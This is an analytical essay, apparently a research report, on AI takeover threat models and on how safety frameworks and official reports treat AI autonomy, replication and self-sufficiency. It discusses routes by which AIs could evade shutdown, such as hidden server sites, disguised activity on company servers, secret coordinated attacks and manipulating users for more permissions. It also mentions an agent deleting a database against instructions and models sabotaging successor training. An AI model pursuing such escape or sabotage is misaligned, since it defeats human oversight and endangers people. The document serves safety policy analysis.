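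### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs with roughly human abilities could overpower humanity if they worked together against it. He leaves aside why they might want to. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run many copies. Using earlier estimates by Cotra, he calculates that it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 1,000 times as many workers as Google or Intel employs. The copies could then earn money, buy or rent more hardware, and find ways to run more copies on it, until there were billions.

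Karnofsky considers the objection that people could unplug the servers. He grants that this would make things harder for the AIs. If everyone could see what the AIs were doing, people could attack the few places with most of the servers and drastically reduce the number of AIs. The AIs would therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers and build equipment. Human allies might rent it for them, so that it belonged to people on paper. The AIs might instead disguise their activity on a company's own servers, or make a deal with a government. Once they had enough weapons and allies, he thinks, people would hesitate to attack them, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

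So Karnofsky's argument depends on the AIs being protected from shutdown, but not on their being physically self-sufficient. People would still make the chips and might still run the power stations. But the more copies there are, the harder they are to protect. Hundreds of millions of copies can run only in very large data centres, whose locations people know. If those data centres held 300 million copies, a hidden site with a thousandth of the hardware could run 300,000, about as many as the staff of a very large company. That is formidable, but far fewer than the population that makes his argument persuasive. Running more copies there would mean buying more chips and electricity, which would make the site harder to hide. Karnofsky expects better software to let a huge population fit into a small space, and if he is right, much of this objection disappears.

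A surprise attack could also make a headquarters unnecessary. If AIs throughout the economy acted at the same moment, people would have to recognise the attack and shut down many data centres before the damage was done. The AIs could win while still depending on human suppliers, provided that t_harm was short enough. But they would have to coordinate in secret and misbehave very little beforehand, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that today's models are not good at holding back. Karnofsky also expects scattered early incidents, and compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a real chance of success.

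Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. AIs that need human labour could contain or enslave people and keep the chip plants running, but if they killed everyone, they would cut off their own supplies.

### MIRI's argument that people will hand over control

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants AI companies to stop before their systems become too powerful to control. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, which gives only its writer's own views, argues that AI won't have to seize anything, because people will connect each new system to whatever makes money or saves lives, and they will connect the most capable system most widely.

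Competition pushes people to stop checking an AI's decisions. The author imagines two investment firms with equally good trading AIs. At one, a team studies each recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows the AI without checking. If the AI is reliably better than human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can trade far more often. But a firm that checks nothing also suffers every mistake in full, and the best models still made many in Epoch's tests. So the pressure to stop checking is strongest where AI is already dependable.

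The author then argues that people won't take control back. A hospital that used to save 100 patients a week adopts AI and saves 200. Anyone who proposes removing the AI is now proposing to let 100 people die each week. This can be written as a simple rule. If switching the system off costs C lives, and leaving it on would cost L lives should it prove dangerous, then switching off saves lives on average only when the chance of danger, p, satisfies

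p > C / L

If a dangerous system would kill 10,000 people and switching the AI off would lose 100 lives, people should switch it off once they think the chance of danger is above 1%. If the AI improves until it saves an extra 1,000 patients a week, the threshold rises to 10%. If the possible disaster grew at the same rate as the benefits, the threshold would not change. A good fallback lowers the threshold. If the hospital's staff could save 150 patients a week without the AI, switching it off would lose only 50 lives, and the threshold would fall to 0.5%.

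The harder problem is agreeing on p. In the author's view, some reasonable-sounding experts will always think one more step is safe, and there will be no authority that every side trusts. The author recalls that when Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting the country's electricity for two minutes in his honour. After an outcry over the cost and danger, it settled for a voluntary minute of dimmed lights. The author calls "we can just shut it down" a fabricated option, because a shutdown is physically possible but there is no good reason to expect one.

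This seems too strong. The essay says it is not at all clear what would happen if a president ordered every AI lab to shut down, but Anthropic has since withdrawn two of its best models on a government order based on evidence the company disputed. Perez gives an older example, US regulators' 2019 order to ground two versions of the Boeing 737. But in both cases customers had alternatives, since airlines had other planes and Claude's users had other models. The examples show that governments can impose a costly stop on one product, but they are much weaker evidence that governments could stop a system that a whole economy relies on.

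In this part of the argument, the AI doesn't need to be independent, because people depend on it and so keep it running. The argument also includes the much bigger claim that such a system could use the resources it manages to build its own power supply and supply chains. Managing a power grid doesn't give an AI robots that can repair the grid, and the evidence on robots and chip plants suggests that this step would take much longer.

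### Bales on power and the need for labour

Even very powerful AIs wouldn't necessarily leave people powerless. Adam Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) distinguishes power over others, the ability to make them do things, from the power to achieve things. One party can gain the second kind without another losing it. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and patients gain too. The usual argument that AIs would seek power concerns this second kind, so it needs further steps to support any conclusion about people losing power.

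Bales distinguishes three ways in which people could lose power. Domination means AIs have illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means people can no longer build decent lives, for example because they can't get food or shelter. Disenfranchisement means humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops, even if daily life remains comfortable.

An AI might want power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Both reasons apply only within what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. A weak AI couldn't control people, and a very strong one might gain little from their work and have little to fear from them. Bales thinks AI might pass through this zone as it improves. He also thinks the zone might not exist, because any AI strong enough to control people might already have no use for them.

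The difference between task capability and physical self-sufficiency suggests that the zone is wider than this. Bales reasons that very advanced systems would gain little from human labour because they could do the work better. But an AI that knew better than any technician how to repair a power line would still need a technician if it had no robot to send. Bales makes a similar allowance in a footnote, noting that AIs might be strong in the ways that let them seize power but weak in others. If Lee is right about robots, AI could fit that description for decades.

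An AI that needs people's labour could trade for it instead of using force. Countries often do this because war is expensive and the aggressor may lose. If an AI attacked people, they might retaliate with the AI systems they still controlled. But Bales cites research which found that, although trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, trade with many partners can make war more likely, because each partner then matters less. Similarly, an AI that could buy its chips from only one country would have a strong reason to keep the peace with it, and less reason once it had several suppliers.

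In a second route to disempowerment, which doesn't involve human labour, AIs might take so many resources that people have too few left. Bales thinks this is likely only if some AIs have long-term goals with no natural limit. An AI whose job is to give one piece of investment advice in the next minute, for example, has no reason to take over the world's farmland.

Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if one grants its assumptions, including that AIs will have such unlimited goals and that force will work better than cooperation. He considers the existing arguments for these assumptions speculative and the question unsettled. This seems a fair verdict on deliberate takeover, but it doesn't apply to the path described in the MIRI piece, in which people give up influence because it is convenient. Bales sets that kind of disempowerment aside at the start.

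### What each outcome requires

"Catastrophe" covers outcomes that need very different amounts of independence.

| Outcome | Independence the AI needs | Who might keep it supplied | What could still prevent or limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single severe accident or attack | Almost none: access, and enough time to act | Its owner, who may not know | Limits on access beforehand; a shutdown only if it comes before the damage |
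| Human misuse | None: the user sets the goal | The user and the AI provider | Closing accounts, unless the user can run the model without a provider |
| Gradual disempowerment | None: it happens because people keep using AI | Customers, companies and governments | Keeping alternatives and the skill to use them |
| Takeover with human workers | High operational autonomy, and protection from shutdown for as long as the takeover lasts | Workers whom it pays, persuades or coerces | Early detection; suppliers and workers who refuse together |
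| Human extinction that the AIs survive | Physical self-sufficiency, or enough stock to last until they reach it | Robots and machines | Intervention before AIs can run the whole supply chain |

The AI doesn't have to be running when most of the damage occurs. Sienicki and Sienicki note that one action could start a chain of failures that continues by itself, for example if power cuts disrupted communications and that delayed repairs. They also warn that such a disaster is very far from extinction. People live all over the world in very different conditions, and anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why none of them would survive or adapt.

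In the table, only extinction that the AIs survive requires physical self-sufficiency, as Cotra argues. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the think tank RAND, similarly thinks an AI would need four things to cause extinction, including the ability to keep running without human support. An AI that stopped when the power failed couldn't go on to attack the survivors. A dependent AI could still contribute to extinction by accident or through misuse, and then stop working.

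The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these risks, responded to Vermeer's research by arguing that if people lost control for good, an AI could take as long as it liked to carry out its plans. It could therefore take over while it still needed human workers, have them build the robots and factories that would replace them, and become self-sufficient afterwards.

This reply is convincing about the order of events, but it assumes that the AI could keep control throughout. While the AI still needed millions of workers, they could strike, as Samsung's staff threatened to do. But they would have to do so before robots had taken over most of the jobs, and quite possibly before they were sure what the AI intended.

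## How do safety frameworks and official reports treat the difference?

AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out in advance what abilities in a model would lead the company to add safeguards or stop. Scientists, regulators and research groups have also written documents that define loss of control. Most of these texts deal with what a model can do when someone supplies everything it needs. Anthropic and OpenAI used to pay more attention to whether a model could get what it needs by itself, but both have removed replication from the abilities that trigger safeguards.

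### What the companies' thresholds measure

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and two concern autonomy, in quite different senses.

One of Anthropic's thresholds covers automated research. It is met if Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost, which is a test of task capability. It is also met if Anthropic sees or expects AI progress at double its usual rate and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing and algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain.

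On November 10, Anthropic disclosed that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Progress at that scale comes from a whole company, including its staff and chips, so Anthropic could meet the threshold without its models becoming any less dependent on the company.

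The other threshold covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", along with "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Because it requires both operational autonomy and access, a model that could only answer questions in a chat window would not meet it, however capable it was. For now, Anthropic mainly has in mind models that work inside AI companies and might tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety. Such a model would need no money or servers of its own, because the company it was sabotaging would provide them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers this danger under the heading "Autonomy threat model 1".

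OpenAI closely tracks three areas under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025): biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower threshold for self-improvement, High, if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would. The higher threshold, Critical, requires either a superhuman research agent or the ability to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. These thresholds measure task capability or its effect on the pace of research.

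OpenAI puts two other abilities in a weaker class, "Research Categories", which have no thresholds. Long-range Autonomy, a form of operational autonomy, is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a serious cyberattack, "without being directed by a human". The other is ARA, which OpenAI defines partly as the ability to "acquire resources to maintain and scale its own operations". This is the closest either company's current policy comes to economic self-sufficiency. But the definition also requires illegal activities that add up to severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, so it excludes an agent that supports itself only through legal work.

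In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity because "with the right tools and access" it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The condition about tools and access is almost the definition of task capability. OpenAI may soon change these rules, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new framework was on the way.

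Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run and sustain more copies of itself on rented hardware. This was closer to economic self-sufficiency than any of the other two companies' current thresholds. Google DeepMind removed it in the 2025 versions and instead committed to assessing abilities that could let a model "undermine human control", such as understanding its own situation and getting round oversight.

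| Company and ability | Key phrase | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: automated research | "fully substitute" | Task capability, or the pace of a whole company |
| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | "extensive access" | Operational autonomy, together with access |
| OpenAI: self-improvement | "research engineer assistant" | Task capability |
| OpenAI: Long-range Autonomy (no threshold) | "without being directed by a human" | Operational autonomy |
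| OpenAI: ARA (no threshold) | "maintain and scale its own operations" | Economic self-sufficiency and replication, when they cause severe harm |
| Google DeepMind: reasoning that could defeat oversight | "undermine human control" | Task capability at evading people |

### Why replication stopped being a trigger

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, made ARA a trigger for stronger safeguards. The next version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), made it a "checkpoint" instead. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but would not have to apply them. Anthropic explained that it had chosen ARA partly to have some threshold while it worked out which threats mattered. It now believed that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, didn't call for the stronger safeguards.

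The test for autonomy also required less than self-sufficiency. An October 2024 note in Anthropic's (2026) online version history gives the benchmark as "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours". Models have since far surpassed that benchmark but have not covered their own costs.

In the same update, Anthropic added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development. It said such an AI could speed up progress until nobody could evaluate the risks in time, and might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields. Anthropic's concern had moved from whether a model could operate outside the company to how much it could do inside. The July 2026 policy has no replication threshold or checkpoint.

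OpenAI took a similar path. Its first framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dates from December 2023, and ARA was then part of a category called Model Autonomy. In April 2025, OpenAI split that category into self-improvement, Long-range Autonomy and ARA, and kept only self-improvement among the abilities it tracks closely. To qualify for close tracking, a risk has to meet five criteria:

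- Someone can describe a plausible path from the ability to severe harm.
- Evaluators can measure the ability.
- The harm would be severe.
- The harm would be new, meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way with the tools of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate, or impossible to remedy once it had begun.

OpenAI thought that the accounts of how ARA and Long-range Autonomy could cause severe harm were not yet mature enough.

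Anthropic thought the ability was not dangerous enough at the level it was testing for, while OpenAI thought nobody had explained the danger well enough. Neither company cited the agent's dependence on people, though that would have been a fair reason. An agent whose copies rent servers like any other customer has not yet done anything catastrophic, and the servers' owners can still close its accounts.

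In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected to OpenAI's reasoning. He thinks it is hopeless to defend only against moves one can describe in detail, especially when the concern is autonomous replication. The objection has some force, because a system that could survive by itself might do harm in ways nobody had listed. But a company can't build safeguards against every ability that might one day matter, and OpenAI kept ARA under study. The stronger complaint is that the evidence has changed since April 2025. Tests now cover the whole replication sequence, so evaluators can measure the ability much better. The remaining obstacle to going beyond study is probably severity.

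### What official reports mean by loss of control

Two official definitions of loss of control lead to different conclusions about an AI that depends on people. The Loss of Control Playbook, published in November 2025 by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, compares them. The definition in the International AI Safety Report, written by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The definition in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, covers "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

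Apollo researchers Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with a coding agent that wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. Its owner could not reliably direct it, so the event could count as loss of control under the Code. It wouldn't count under the International AI Safety Report, because control was easy to regain.

The same would be true of much worse events. Suppose an agent on a rented server crippled hospitals over a weekend, and the server's owner closed the account on Monday. However many patients died, this would arguably not be a loss of control as the International AI Safety Report defines it, because people always had a clear path to regaining control. An AI that depends on one supplier can hardly meet that definition unless something prevents the supplier from acting. It could meet the Code's definition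 much more easily, because a person can be able to unplug a system and still be unable to direct it.

The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report separates active from passive loss of control. In the active kind, AI systems undermine human control, for instance by hiding what they are doing or resisting shutdown. In the passive kind, people stop exercising real control, perhaps because they trust the systems too much or can't understand their decisions. The report lists abilities that could help a system undermine control, including planning and acting as an agent, deception, persuasion, hacking, AI development, and autonomous replication and adaptation.

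Replication is therefore one item among many, and none of the others implies that a system could support itself financially. The list also applies mainly to active loss of control. Passive loss of control depends on what people hand over to AI, so a model that cannot copy itself could be central to it, like the AI in the MIRI essay's hospital.

The Code takes more account of a model's surroundings. It lists self-replication as a possible source of loss of control, and an appendix sets out sources of risk that developers should consider. Some are abilities, including operating autonomously and self-replicating, and others are tendencies of the model. A third group covers affordances and circumstances, such as access to tools and computing power, how the developer releases the model, and how much human oversight there is. The list covers most of what a test of task capability leaves out, but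 it is more about what the model could reach than what it needs, and only computing power is plainly both.

### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues thought these definitions too inconsistent to guide policy, so they reviewed 130 works for the scenarios researchers describe when they write about loss of control. They found 40, but only 12 were concrete enough for a rough estimate of the economic damage. They judged scenarios by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt, rather than whether the AI system keeps running. An engineered virus, for example, can go on spreading long after the AI that designed it has stopped.

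| Degree | What it covers | Rough boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion, adapted from a US government threshold for events of national importance |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but possible | Between the two |
| Strict loss of control | The most severe and permanent events, such as human extinction | Existential catastrophe |

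The estimates for the 12 scenarios run from $30 billion to $550 trillion, so none falls under deviation, though the real incidents of 2026 probably would. Stix and colleagues also used the same dollar figure for severity and persistence, because the scenarios gave too little detail to separate them. This hides a distinction that matters for dependent systems, since a one-day attack can be extremely severe but very easy to interrupt if anyone notices it in time.

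None of the degrees of loss of control that Stix and colleagues define depends on whether an AI could sustain itself, although that ability matters for strict loss of control if the AI intends to outlast people. They also exclude gradual human disempowerment as too uncertain for their method, so their scale leaves out much of the passive loss of control described in the International AI Safety Report.

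### Apollo's case for managing access

Stix and colleagues focus on three things outside the model that people can control now, rather than recommending a list of dangerous abilities. They argue that researchers understand too little about how a model's abilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control, and they report disagreement over whether an AI would need to replicate itself.

- Deployment context is the use a system is for and the setting in which it runs. They suggest asking whether the setting is high-stakes, such as critical infrastructure, the military or AI research, and whether a failure could spread to other systems.
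- On affordances, they suggest removing any that the task doesn't need and thinking through every action that the rest would allow.
- Permissions are what the system has authorisation to do with its affordances. They suggest granting the minimum that the task requires.

For example, an agent that handles refunds for a shop needs access to the payment system as an affordance. It might have permission to issue refunds of up to $50, with a clerk approving anything larger. The shop would not need to know whether the model could replicate itself.

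Stix and colleagues acknowledge that this approach has a weakness, because more advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more affordances or permissions. Economic and strategic pressure will also push people to use AI in more sensitive settings with fewer limits. They therefore think it likely that society will reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get by themselves, enough resources, access and ability to cause a loss of control. Either misalignment or a plain malfunction could then trigger one, so even solving alignment would not remove the danger. People would have to prevent a loss of control indefinitely, using emergency plans, monitoring and limits on what systems can affect.

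The phrase "could get by themselves" brings self-sufficiency into this account. The vulnerable state could include both an AI whose owners give it plenty of resources and an AI that can rent its own servers. But the first AI's owners could take those resources back, while the second AI might replace whatever it lost.

### The same test score under each document

Suppose a developer tests a new model in a sandbox, and the model passes every stage of a replication test like RepliBench. The table shows what the developer would conclude from that result and what else it would have to find out.

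| Document | Conclusion from the score | What else the developer would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | Stronger safeguards are necessary | Nothing further |
| Anthropic's 2024 policy | Test further, and prepare stronger safeguards faster | How close the model is to the other thresholds |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | No threshold crossed, but relevant to the case that the model is safe | How far people rely on the model, and what it has access to |
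| OpenAI's 2025 framework | No safeguards follow directly | Whether the model's skills reach a cybersecurity threshold |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 framework | No threshold crossed by replication itself | Whether the model could evade oversight |
| EU Code of Practice | A source of loss-of-control risk to assess and, if necessary, reduce | The model's tools, computing power, release and oversight |
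| International AI Safety Report | The model has one of the relevant abilities | Whether the model would use it, and whether people could regain control |
| Apollo's Playbook | Little about the risk of a particular use | Where the model will run, and with which affordances and permissions |

The cybersecurity condition in OpenAI's row could determine which safeguards, if any, apply to a model that acquires its own computers. OpenAI's definition of ARA excludes anything a model does using abilities that OpenAI tracks in other categories. If the model got its computers by hacking, OpenAI would assess it under the cybersecurity thresholds, which carry demanding safeguards, but no tracked category would apply if it rented them with money from honest work, even though it would then be closer to economic self-sufficiency.

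A high score would also prove less than Anthropic's 2023 response suggests, because passing component tasks in a sandbox is weak evidence that a model can do the whole job. But because a high score triggers no automatic response today, much depends on the developer's judgement. Two careful developers could both follow the current policies and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

### Capability thresholds or access?

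The best argument for capability thresholds is that a developer can test a model before anyone has decided how to use it. Evaluators can give the model good tools, switch off its refusals and see what it can do. OpenAI tries to do this but treats the result as a lower limit, since users may later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities. One set of tests can also inform decisions about thousands of uses, whereas an assessment of access has to be repeated for each customer and each new tool.

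Access can also change by accident, as when a set-up error put Anthropic's security tests online. Releasing a model's weights changes access permanently, because the developer can no longer monitor users, revoke access or repair the safeguards. Toh and Jain cite work in which researchers removed the safety training of a model with public weights for less than $200 of computing. A judgement about access made when the weights are released therefore soon loses its value.

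Capability thresholds have turned out to be harder to measure than they sound. In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that ruling out its threshold for automated research was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It clarified the definition in April and revised it in July, so that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, however much AI was speeding it up. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had extensive private data from the company, but still could not settle whether Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the threshold. It found it plausible that they had, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

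A capability threshold also becomes less useful once most leading models have passed it, because it no longer helps a developer distinguish more dangerous uses from less dangerous ones. In a hypothetical example, a company has 200 uses of a model that include the network access and payment accounts replication would require. It thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is able to replicate, so the expected number of uses in which the model has both the ability and the means is 20. A year later, a new model certainly has the ability, but the company has cut the number of uses with that access to 10. The expected number is now 10, so the risk has halved even though the new model has crossed the capability threshold.

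That calculation assumes that the model doesn't get the missing access in any of the other 990 uses. If the more capable model got it in 2% of them, by deceiving a user or exploiting a flaw, that would add about 20 uses, for a total of around 30, and the company would be worse off than before. The value of limits on access therefore depends on task capability, and a developer has to test whether the model can get round the limits as well as whether it could replicate without them.

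The two approaches work best together, and current frameworks combine them more than their thresholds suggest. OpenAI's framework calls for a new assessment when the conditions of use change significantly, such as when a model's weights are released. It also accepts the argument that a possibly misaligned model is safe because it lacks channels for doing harm, or "mechanisms to persist sufficiently". METR's assessment of possible rogue deployments shows that outsiders can examine a model's surroundings if companies give them access.

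Safety frameworks and official reports still mostly don't examine how AI systems get the resources they depend on. A developer can list a model's tools and permissions, but neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's has a threshold for how easily a model could replace its servers, accounts or income if people withdrew them. Neither has a threshold for physical self-sufficiency, which is understandable in rules about a company's own models, since it depends on robots and factories that other firms build. But a developer could follow its framework exactly for years without having reason to notice that AI systems were coming to need fewer people.
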